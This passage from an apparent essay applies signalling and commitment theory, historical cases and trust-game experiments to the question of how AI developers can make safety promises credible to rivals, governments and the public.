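Suppose an observer starts with a prior of 0.5 that a developer is restrained rather than opportunistic. Restrained developers make a certain sacrifice 90% of the time, and opportunists make it 30% of the time. Among 100 developers, 50 of each type, 45 restrained developers and 15 opportunists would make the sacrifice. If the observer sees a developer make it, the probability that the developer is restrained should rise to 45/60, or 0.75. If the developer declines, the probability should fall to 5/40, or about 0.13, because only 5 restrained developers would decline, compared with 35 opportunists.

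Whether 0.75 is enough depends on what the observer is deciding. A customer might accept a one-in-four chance of choosing a bad supplier if switching is easy, but a government deciding whether to let a company run a dangerous system unsupervised probably would not accept the same risk.

The observer's initial belief also matters, since a belief of 0.1 would rise only to 0.25 after the same sacrifice. More sacrifices help if each gives fresh evidence. A second one with the same rates, independent of the first, would raise the belief from 0.75 to 0.9. But a patient opportunist that has decided to pose as restrained will probably make both sacrifices, or even five, and then those after the first add little.

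### Four kinds of cost

Sacrifices also differ in when the actor bears the loss and in whether the loss depends on its later conduct. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. A leader who sinks costs spends money at once, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever he does next. A leader who ties his hands arranges to suffer later if he breaks his word, typically by making a public commitment that voters would punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

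*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four types of costly signal by when the cost falls and whether it depends on the actor's later conduct. To the two types already recognised, it adds instalment costs, which an actor will incur in the future however it behaves, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can offset later by keeping its word. Quek's experiments suggest that all four types can make a threat more believable when the cost is high.

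| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building an expensive laboratory for testing models |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Signing a contract to pay a penalty if it releases an untested model |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying every year for outsiders to track how it uses its chips |
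| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Depositing money with a trustee, who returns it only if the company keeps its safety promises |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in 2023. It listed investment in models that are easier to understand (more "interpretable") as a reducible cost. This example fits the definition loosely, because a company may recover the expense by selling a better product whether or not it keeps its promises. A trustee, by contrast, would return the deposit only if the company had kept them.

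Sunk costs and instalment costs both have the same problem as the equal loss in the example above. The actor bears them whatever it does later, so they give an opportunist no reason to behave well, and a patient opportunist will accept them in order to be trusted. Instalment costs have the further weakness, noted by Quek, that an actor may be able to stop incurring them. If a developer can cancel its contract with the outside inspectors, observers must guess how long the inspections will last, and the developer may need to tie its hands to make even the instalments believable.

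Tying hands suits an honest actor better, because an actor that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty. But the penalty must exceed what an opportunist could gain by breaking the promise, and someone must be able and willing to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Other countries could punish a broken promise only while they still had some power over the United States. Customers and courts have more power over a company, at least while it depends on them.

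A deposit doesn't rely on anyone's anger, since the trustee already holds the money. The parties still have to agree on how much to deposit and when to return it. If the return date is fixed, an opportunist can wait until it has the money back before breaking its commitments. Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement that need never end, in which a country keeps some of its AI chips abroad and uses them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if that country broke its commitments. They acknowledge that governments are very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

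Most real sacrifices combine several kinds of cost. A developer that delays a model for six months loses revenue, which is a sunk cost. Announcing the delay also ties its hands a little, because releasing the model after two months would embarrass the developer.

Patell and Guest separate all of these costs from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of doing harm rather than making it costly. A country might, for instance, build only AI systems that could not help attack its rivals, or that would refuse to. Rivals who were certain of this would be fully reassured, whatever they thought of the government. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and a system built for ordinary research might still help invent a weapon.

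### Why reassurance is harder than threat

Fearon's leaders want others to believe that they will fight, whereas an AI developer that gives something up wants others to believe that it will not take advantage of them. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that the second task, reassurance, is systematically harder, though not impossible.

A state that intends to fight can often prove it without giving up much. It can stake its reputation on a public threat, which does it no harm if it means to carry the threat out. It can also buy weapons, which it would need in a war anyway. A peaceful state usually has to expose itself to prove its intentions. If it cuts its army, it becomes more vulnerable both to the state it hopes to reassure and to third parties that may be hostile.

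Yoder stresses that a good signal has to hurt dishonest senders but need not hurt honest ones. The main ways of reassuring other states hurt both, so honest states hold back, and their weak gestures are easy to copy. The same can happen with AI developers, because a company that slows down out of genuine concern loses customers to competitors, just as an opportunist would. If this loss reduced the share of restrained developers making the sacrifice from 90% to 40%, while 30% of opportunists still made it, seeing the sacrifice would raise an observer's belief that a developer is restrained from 0.5 to just 0.57.

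An honest actor may also decline to make a sacrifice because someone else is already making it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain found it hard to tell whether the United States, a rising and protectionist power, opposed an open world economy or was content to let Britain maintain it. Similarly, an AI developer that wants strict safety testing may let a richer competitor pay to develop the tests, and outsiders could mistake its inaction for indifference.

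Growing power makes reassurance harder still. A weak state behaves well partly because stronger states could punish it. If it is hostile and expects to grow, it has reason to appear harmless until they can no longer do so. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because good relations with the United States protected its economic rise. Growing power makes threats more believable, however, because a rising state will be even more willing to fight once it is stronger.

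A developer that expects to build far more capable systems is in a similar position. Today it depends on investors, customers, staff and regulators, and its good conduct may reflect that dependence. Its present conduct is therefore limited evidence of how it would behave if it had a system that gave it a decisive advantage over all of them.

Yoder describes two ways observers can learn more from an actor's good behaviour by changing the conditions under which it occurs. An established power can restrain a rising state to a limited degree whatever it does, which reduces the reward for feigning good intentions. Or it can withdraw from one region and see how the rising state acts there without the constraint. A regulator could similarly impose the same basic rules on every frontier developer, so that none could escape them by appearing trustworthy, or give a company more freedom in a low-risk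 area and inspect the results. The risk of the second method is that a patient opportunist may recognise the test and behave well until the stakes are higher.

### Wealth, mixed motives and hidden costs

A rich company can afford sacrifices that would ruin a poor one, so observers who judge developers by how much money they give up may trust a wealthy opportunist over an honest start-up. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer, and the same is true of a company.

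This is a good reason to discount large donations and lost revenue, but it applies less to giving up control. Wealth does not make it easier for an opportunist that wants control to give it up. An honest start-up can let outsiders block its releases as readily as a large developer can, provided the delays do not bankrupt it. Patell and Guest suggest that the size of deposits could grow with the economy.

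A sacrifice is harder to interpret when the developer may also have selfish reasons for making it. A developer might publish a model's weights to weaken a competitor that sells a similar model, postpone a launch because the product does not work yet, or accept a veto because it helps to recruit idealistic engineers. Yoder shows how easily states can exploit such ambiguity. In the 1930s Nazi Germany presented its expansion as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans, a limited aim that other powers might tolerate. A company can likewise say that it took a self-interested step for the sake of safety, or that a worrying step was commercially necessary.

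A sacrifice that benefits the company making it can still be evidence of that company's intentions, but the evidence is weaker if an opportunist would receive the same benefit. In the example, the restrained developer gave up little by accepting the veto, and its acceptance still distinguished it from the opportunist. Suppose accepting the veto also makes hiring easier, which is worth 3 to either company. The opportunist's net loss from the veto falls from 15 to 12, which is less than the 14 it would gain from being trusted. It now accepts, and observers can no longer tell the two companies apart. When observers judge a sacrifice, they should therefore subtract any advantage that an untrustworthy company would also enjoy, and give less weight to a sacrifice that has become fashionable among investors or recruits.

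Outsiders may also not know how much a company gave up. Only the company knows how much it would have earned from an earlier launch, or whether the model was ready. CSET warns that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A developer may believe it has given up a great deal while officials see a routine business decision, or officials may admire a concession that required no sacrifice.

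However, observers only need to know whether an untrustworthy company would have refused to make the sacrifice, and the terms of some sacrifices help them judge this without exact figures. Anyone with access to the legal documents can read which decisions a veto covers and who appoints the people who hold it. A claim about revenue lost to caution, by contrast, depends on the company's own forecasts. An arrangement that outsiders can inspect is therefore better evidence than an expensive one whose cost they must take on trust.

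Patell and Guest point out that, for inspection to work, a rival state would have to check the AI systems it knows about and also satisfy itself that no others exist. An opportunistic company would give up little by accepting a veto over its declared models if it could train another one in secret.

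## Commitment theory: when a promise survives temptation and rivals

A developer may sincerely promise to test every model before release and still break the promise two years later, even if its managers' values have not changed. A competitor may have caught up, or money may be short, making the promise harder to keep than anyone expected. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the course that was best to promise is no longer the best to follow when the time comes.

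*Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) describes how the commitment problem affects even a ruler who cares only about his subjects' welfare. He has borrowed money and must tax people's work to repay it, which discourages them from working. Because the lenders have already handed over their money, defaulting would do less damage than the tax, so he would be tempted to default. Lenders who foresee this will not lend, so the ruler would be better off if he could make default impossible.

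### The power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided that others can see they have done so and that they cannot undo it. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

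The seller can escape the bet by paying the third person a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, because buying them all off would be expensive. A safety promise that a developer makes to a single business partner has the same weakness, since the developer can pay the partner to release it from the promise.

The buyer binds himself to get more out of the seller, but people can also bind themselves to reassure someone. Schelling points out that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a company's privileges. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign contracts. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence and might mean it, but the promise alone would not bind him. His best hope may be to confess to some crime of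 his own, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

A promise is also of little use if nobody can tell whether it has been kept. Schelling mentions a country that agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", which no one can measure, and suggests naming a figure instead. A developer's pledge to take reasonable care is similarly vague. A pledge to give a named laboratory thirty days with every new model is easy to check, although a company could keep it and still ignore whatever the laboratory found.

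### How the English crown became a reliable borrower

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that a ruler can win lenders' confidence either by building a record of paying his debts or by accepting rules he cannot escape. They found that the first had very rarely worked. Wars were expensive and put rulers' survival at risk, and a king who may soon lose his throne cares little about his credit years later.

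England's Stuart kings had a poor record as borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan every year. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% and did not repay the loan until 1628. In 1672 it partly repudiated debts of more than £1 million.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Afterwards, only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could refuse spending and audit past spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament assigned particular taxes to particular loans, so the king could not decide each year whether to pay the interest. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government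 had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost access to further loans.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders were supplying far more money at lower interest rates, which suggests they thought default had become much less likely.

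Parliament also made the promise easier to keep by granting the king enough regular revenue to fight France without cheating his creditors. It had twice removed a king, so it could plausibly threaten to remove another. North and Weingast think England might have developed more like France if the Crown had possessed a standing army. They stress that Parliament's side forced these limits on the Crown, often violently. The English case is therefore good evidence that real constraints earn trust, but weak evidence that powerful actors will accept them voluntarily.

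Stasavage thinks the constraints explain only part of the change. He finds that English credit still varied after 1688, depending on which party controlled the two houses of Parliament and the ministries. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting on the debt. Lenders were safer when they belonged to a wider coalition, the Whig party, whose members voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. In France, a 1715 plan would have limited the king's power in order to repudiate his debts. A veto protects people only if those who hold it share their interests or need their support. An AI developer's users would gain little from a veto held by investors who wanted the product released early.

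### When the penalty outweighs the gain

A simple inequality covers most of these cases. A promise holds as long as

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from breaking it.

This assumes that the company keeps the gain even if outsiders catch it, and that it treats a 50% chance of losing 40 the same as a certain loss of 20.

Suppose a developer has promised three months of outside testing before each release. If it skips the tests, it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing 40 in fines and customers, so the expected penalty is 20. In a quiet market, releasing a model three months early is worth 15, so the developer keeps its promise. Then a competitor announces a similar model. Releasing early to be first is now worth 30, so the developer does better by breaking its promise. The promise would hold if the penalty rose above 60 or the chance of detection rose above 75%.

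The managers may have been sincere when they made the promise. Outsiders could infer from their years of compliance that the gain had stayed below 20, but little about what the managers would do if it reached 30. Sincerity helps somewhat, because people who dislike breaking their word suffer an extra loss when they do. If that loss is certain and equal to 5, the promise survives any gain up to 25, but not a gain of 30.

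Financial trouble has the opposite effect, as it did for the Stuarts. If the company has an even chance of going bankrupt before it has to pay the penalty, the expected penalty falls to 10, and the company would skip the tests even for a gain of 15. A good reputation is thus least reliable when the company is at risk of failing, which is when North and Weingast think formal constraints matter most.

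The settlement after 1688 shifted all three parts of the inequality in favor of repayment. The threat of removal raised the penalty for default, audits made detection more likely, and new tax revenue reduced the gain from defaulting. A developer that wanted to strengthen a promise could likewise sign a contract with heavy damages, admit inspectors, and keep enough cash in reserve to survive a delayed launch.

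### Promises by an actor that is growing stronger

A promise by an actor that expects to become much more powerful is weak on all three counts. The actor will have more to gain from breaking its word, others will find it harder to punish the actor, and the actor may be better able to hide its actions. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In their formal model of American restraint, a promise not to threaten rivals' survival holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from dominating them. Such a penalty would restrain aggressive and peaceful governments alike, so it would protect the rivals, but they could not tell from the promise which kind they faced.

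Governments also change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A rival may trust the current president but not the next one, or may fear that power will corrupt the current one. Suppose a preventive war would leave the rival 20 units worse off, and American domination would leave it 100 units worse off. If the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive successor, the rival will refrain from attacking only while it puts the chance of such a change at 20% or less.

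For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures. American officials could hold regular talks with rivals, and the government could appoint people with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could gain more oversight of secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes. Each measure is weak alone, and a new president could replace the officials.

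Other proposed mechanisms would need new technology or a very different political climate. "Active shields" would be weapons built to fire only in response to an attack. Under "automatic degradation", an American first strike would disable some of the country's own key assets, such as military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But each side would have reason to feed false signals to the sensors that trigger these systems, and a false alarm could leave a country defenceless. Assets deposited abroad would be vulnerable too, because a government strong enough to dominate its rivals might take them back.

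Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to make credible if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They think rivals will more likely be unsure on both points, in which case partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack and might be needed only until the rivals caught up. This is reasonable, but rivals could become certain as American systems improved, and the measures would then be weakest when rivals were most afraid.

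A company's promises are easier to enforce because the state can punish the company for breaking them. That advantage would shrink if the company came to control systems that the state depended on.

### How competition reduces caution

So far the gain from breaking a promise has been a given number, but in a race it depends on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

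Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. With an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

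| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut its precautions. This makes it harder to build trust through openness, because inspections that reveal whether a company is keeping its promises may also reveal how far ahead it is.

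The model can be used to test a common objection to restraint, that a developer which limits itself only lets a less careful one take the lead. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it contains no regulators or customers and the winner takes everything.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.5, with an enmity of 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, equal to its lead, because the rival would have to drop every precaution just to draw level. The risk of disaster is then 60%. If the leader instead binds itself to full safety and the rival believes it, the leader's score falls to −0.1, and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The rival also wants to avoid a disaster, so it takes as many precautions as it can while still winning. The leader loses the race, but the risk falls to about 40%.

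The objection is right if a third team, with a capability of 0.4, is also in the race. Once the leader drops back, the second team has to stay ahead of the third. Its lead is only 0.1, so it can't raise its safety level above 0.1 without falling behind, and the risk rises to 90%. The objection is also right if the rival takes no precautions regardless of what the leader does, because disaster is then certain if the rival wins. The rival might behave this way because it is reckless, or because it doubts the leader's promise and keeps racing after the leader has slowed down.

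Restraint by one developer is therefore most dangerous when it has many rivals or when they doubt that the restraint is real. Frontier AI has several competitors, so the objection is a serious one. Even so, a leader can use its lead for safety work without losing first place, and the objection does not justify using less of the lead that way.

### Unilateral and conditional promises

A developer can avoid some of this risk by promising to hold back only if its rivals do the same. How easy this promise is to keep depends partly on how dangerous the developers think the race is. In this example, two developers each receive 20 if both hold back. Winning the race yields 50 and losing it yields −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race may also end in a disaster that subtracts 100 from each developer's payoff, whoever caused it. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

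| What happens | 10% risk of disaster | 30% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 20 | 20 |
| It races and the other holds back | 35 | 5 |
| Both race | 8 | −16 |
| It holds back and the other races | −19 | −37 |

At a risk of 10%, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains 15 by breaking an agreement to hold back, so the agreement needs a penalty. The earlier penalty of 40 with a 50% chance of detection would be enough, since the expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain. At a risk of 30%, a developer that expects the other to hold back prefers to do so too. The agreement then needs little enforcement, but each developer must still believe that the other will hold back.

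Both developers may also go on racing at either level of risk, because neither gains by stopping alone. A worse disaster would not change this, since a developer that stops while the other races faces the same danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a similar result, in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Either outcome is possible in the 30% column, depending on what each side expects of the other.

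*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the better choice whatever a rival does. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, restraint makes a rival less likely to race, a benefit that the table leaves out.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled conditional promises directly. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round a developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster. Unsafe work may end in a setback that wipes out the risk-taker's own gains. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, there are three cases:

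- Below a 33% risk of a setback, the developers do better as a group by working unsafely.
- Between 33% and about 78%, they would do better as a group by working safely, but individual advantage pushes them into unsafe work.
- Above about 78%, they choose safety without any outside pressure.

Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle range but holds back useful innovation when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore let developers sign a safety agreement before they start, which takes effect only if both sign. If a developer signs and then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A partner that punishes also loses some of its own speed. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment, but it has no slower competitor to exploit, because developers that are willing to sign will work safely only if their partner has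 also signed.

In simulations where developers copied whichever strategies had done best, these agreements produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone. They also left developers free to take risks when the risk was low. The model assumes that partners or institutions can notice unsafe work and slow the offender down. It also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which set out the underlying model, the risk falls on the unsafe developer alone. If a disaster also harmed the public, taking risks in the low-risk case would be much less attractive than it is in the model, and voluntary signing would be a poor substitute for law.

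Unilateral and conditional promises lose credibility in different ways. A unilateral promise is easy to check because outsiders need to watch only one company, and that company cannot blame anyone else for a breach. But the company must keep the promise even when a rival surges ahead, which is when it would gain most from breaking it. Observers who expect that to happen will doubt the promise from the start unless the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain.

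A company is less tempted to break a conditional promise, since it may stop holding back when its rivals do. But the condition also gives it an excuse, because it can say that a rival moved first, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether this is true. Schelling made a related point about threats, that any visible loophole makes them less believable. A conditional promise also reveals less about the company's intentions, because an opportunist that expects its rivals to refuse can make the offer without giving anything up. It would help if the promise named the rivals, defined what counts as a breach, and let someone other than the company decide whether one has occurred.

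Conditional promises can also fail. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a small model of players who respond to their opponent's last move. In that model, early aggressive choices and the reactions to them can lead to lasting unsafe development, even though some players would have stayed safe if their opponents had.

Schelling suggested that parties who distrust each other divide a bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, each will be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Two developers could start by each delaying a minor release for a week, and agree to longer delays only after both had kept their word. The method works because each side still has something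 to lose by cheating. It would fail at a step that gave one developer a decisive lead, since that developer would no longer need the other's cooperation.

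## Experiments on voluntary sacrifice and trust

Models of signalling and commitment assume that observers compare how much an honest actor and a dishonest one would lose by making a sacrifice, and use this to decide how much to trust the actor. People may reason quite differently. Experimenters can test this because they control who gives something up, how much that person loses and whether the sacrifice is voluntary.

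Many of these experiments use the trust game. Two strangers, an investor and a trustee, each start with 10 units of money. The investor can send any part of this to the trustee, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns 20 of the tripled 30, both finish with 20. But the trustee could keep everything and finish with 40, leaving the investor with nothing. If both players were selfish and knew it, the investor would send nothing and both would stay at 10. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

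### Giving up the power to punish

In Fehr and Rockenbach's *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), every investor named the amount he wanted back from the trustee. Some investors could also choose whether to announce a fine of 4 units for a trustee who returned less, and the trustee knew which they had chosen. The other investors had no such option. The 238 players, students at the University of Bonn, played once, anonymously and for real money. Investors earned about €4 on average and trustees about €7.

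A selfish trustee would return nothing without the threat of a fine and at most 4 units with it, so making the threat should have been profitable. The table gives the averages from the first experiment, in units of money.

| | Investor waived the fine | No fine existed | Investor threatened the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| Amount sent | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Amount returned | 12.5 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
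| Share of the tripled sum returned | 47.6% | 40.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor's final earnings | 13.8 | 11.3 | 9.2 |

Investors who threatened the fine did worst. Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that the threat reduced the amount returned by about 4.6 units, even after controlling for how much investors sent and how much they asked for back.

The evidence that people reward a sacrifice is weaker. Trustees faced no threat in either of the first two columns, but they returned 12.5 units when the investor had given up the fine and 7.8 when the investor had never had that option. Much of the gap arises because investors who gave up the fine also sent more, so trustees had more to return. As a share of the money received, the gap is seven percentage points, and with so few pairs it could be due to chance.

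Trustees' reactions also depended on how much the investor asked for. When investors asked for an amount that would leave them richer than the trustees, trustees returned 22% of the tripled sum under threat of a fine and 60% when the investor had waived it. When investors asked for an equal split or less, the figures were 35% and 43%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Trustees apparently objected less to the fine itself than to its use for an unfair gain. Fehr and Rockenbach point out that punishment increases cooperation in other experiments, where people punish freeloaders for the good of a group. An outside rule that protects the public may therefore cause less resentment than these averages suggest.

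Two-thirds of the investors who could threaten a fine did so. Fehr and Rockenbach suspected that these investors had misjudged the fine's effect, so in a second experiment they first showed investors charts of how earlier trustees had responded. Of the 50 investors, 34 still chose the fine. It seems that many people will keep a power to punish even after learning that those who gave it up did better.

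These results concern how people treat an investor who shows restraint, but a frontier AI developer is more often in the trustee's position. Customers give it their data and governments leave it largely free to act, and it then decides how to use that data and freedom. The developer needs something it can give up before customers and governments decide whether to trust it.

### Deposits that a cheat would lose

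In hostage posting, a trustee hands over something valuable and agrees to forfeit it if he cheats. In the example above, keeping all 30 units leaves the trustee 20 better off than returning 20 would, so the deposit must be worth more than 20 to him to make cheating unprofitable.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, explains that a deposit can also compensate the investor if the trustee cheats, and can show that the trustee is reliable. Like education in Spence's model, a deposit works as a signal only if posting it is a greater burden for an unreliable trustee than for a reliable one. Raub's example is a new employee who buys a house near his workplace. The purchase is a small burden for someone who means to stay, but it weakens the bargaining position of someone who hopes for an offer from another city.

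In Raub's fuller model, a trustee may also lose the deposit through bad luck. If an honest trustee has a 20% chance of losing it this way, and being trusted raises his earnings from 10 to 20, he will not risk a deposit worth more than 50, because his expected loss would exceed the 10 he gains. A cheat always loses the deposit. Before counting that loss, cheating earns him 20 more than honesty, so the deposit must be worth more than 25 to deter him, since honesty reduces his expected loss by 80% of its value. Any deposit between 25 and 50 will therefore work. If the chance of bad luck is 40%, an honest trustee will risk no more than 25, but deterring a cheat takes more than 33, so no deposit will work.

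Even an honest developer might therefore refuse to make a large deposit if it would forfeit the money after any accident involving its models. It could more easily accept losing the money for something it controls, such as releasing a model without the promised tests. But the public may care most about being compensated for accidents. Raub surveyed experiments that he ran with Gideon Keren and others by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, and concluded that deposits strongly affect trust and cooperation when they compensate the injured player. A company that promised to pay the people it harmed might gain more trust than one that promised the same sum to the state.

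Both players can also post deposits, as rival developers might. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) studied this in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player decides whether to post a deposit, learns what the other has done, and then chooses whether to cooperate. A player whose deposit is larger than what he could gain by cheating no longer has a reason to cheat, and the other player can see this.

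### Offering a deposit and agreeing to one

A deposit makes cheating equally unprofitable whether the trustee offered it or someone demanded it. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) tested whether people treat voluntary and demanded deposits differently.

In their first experiment, 193 Japanese students read a real newspaper article about a well-known instrument maker that had recalled electric pianos because they might give shocks. They then read that the company had let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory, and had promised to close the factory if the committee caught managers in any deception. Half the students read that the company had volunteered to do this, and half that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it. In both versions, the committee found nothing wrong and disbanded. On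 a five-point scale, students rated the company's motives 3.81 on average if it had volunteered and 2.77 if it had not. They also thought the company was more competent if it had volunteered.

The committee had disbanded in both accounts and no longer restrained the company, so the students were judging the company's character rather than the strength of the controls on it.

The second experiment, with 307 students, used a fast-food chain that had bought chicken from Thailand during the 2004 bird flu outbreak. Some of the students read nothing about inspections. Nakayachi and Watabe also measured opinions of the chain before and after the bad news.

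| Measure | Chain offered inspections | Chain agreed on demand | No inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating of its motives | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Change in rating of its ability | −0.12 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Willingness to eat there afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Volunteering for inspections restored the chain's reputation almost completely, while accepting the same inspections when they were demanded did little for it. But the students were equally willing to eat there in both cases. Evidently they did not need to admire the chain's motives once someone had checked its restaurants. Nakayachi and Watabe suggest that taste and convenience may have masked an effect of volunteering. That is possible, but those factors did not mask the effect of the inspections.

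In the third experiment, 43 students played a trust game with 500 yen (about $5). Their partner, secretly a member of the research team, was to take the money to another room to have it tripled, and could then leave with all of it. He left his wallet and phone as a deposit. With some students he offered to do this, and with others the experimenter told him to. The students gave him about the same amount either way.

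The experimenter then pretended that the deposit had been a mistake and restarted the game without it. Students whose partner had volunteered now sent more than before, and the others sent less. While the wallet lay in the room, they had little need to judge the man's character, but once he took it back, his earlier willingness to leave it was useful evidence about him.

The sample was small, but voluntary and required deposits protected the students equally well while they were in place, and trust lasted after the deposit ended only when it had been voluntary. If the same applied to AI developers, a law requiring them to accept an outside veto could protect the public without improving anyone's opinion of the companies. A company that volunteered for the same veto might keep some public trust even if the veto later lapsed. It might not deserve that trust, since an opportunist could volunteer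 for a temporary veto to gain more freedom afterwards.

Outside a laboratory, it is also harder to know whether an offer is voluntary. Nakayachi and Watabe told the students that it was, but a real company may volunteer a week before a new law would have forced it to act. Observers who know this should give it less credit.

Nakayachi and Watabe cite Paul Slovic's 1993 survey about a nuclear power plant. Giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists legal authority to shut the plant down was the only event he asked about that substantially raised trust. This is close to an external veto, although Slovic did not specify whether the plant had offered it. Imposed controls can fail to reassure customers. After inspectors found a cow with BSE ("mad cow disease") in Japan, the government greatly tightened its checks on beef, but many consumers still avoided beef for a long time.

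### Whether observers respond to the cost

The piano maker's promise to close its factory was easy to recognise as a serious sacrifice. People may be less impressed by an ordinary loss of money, even when they know about it.

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three experiments in which some players sent threats and others decided whether to back down. Quek randomly gave some senders more reason than others to carry out their threats, and let senders pay a nonrefundable sum to show they were serious. The determined senders were more likely to pay, as signalling theory predicts. But the players who received the threats backed down about as often whether or not the sender had paid. When a threat cost nothing, 51% of recipients backed down online and 56% in the laboratory. Similarly, a company's managers could believe that an expensive delay had proved their sincerity while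 the public hardly responded to it.

Quek's later experiments, on the four kinds of costly signal, suggest one reason. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each person was told about one kind of cost the threat had carried, at one level on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

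| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

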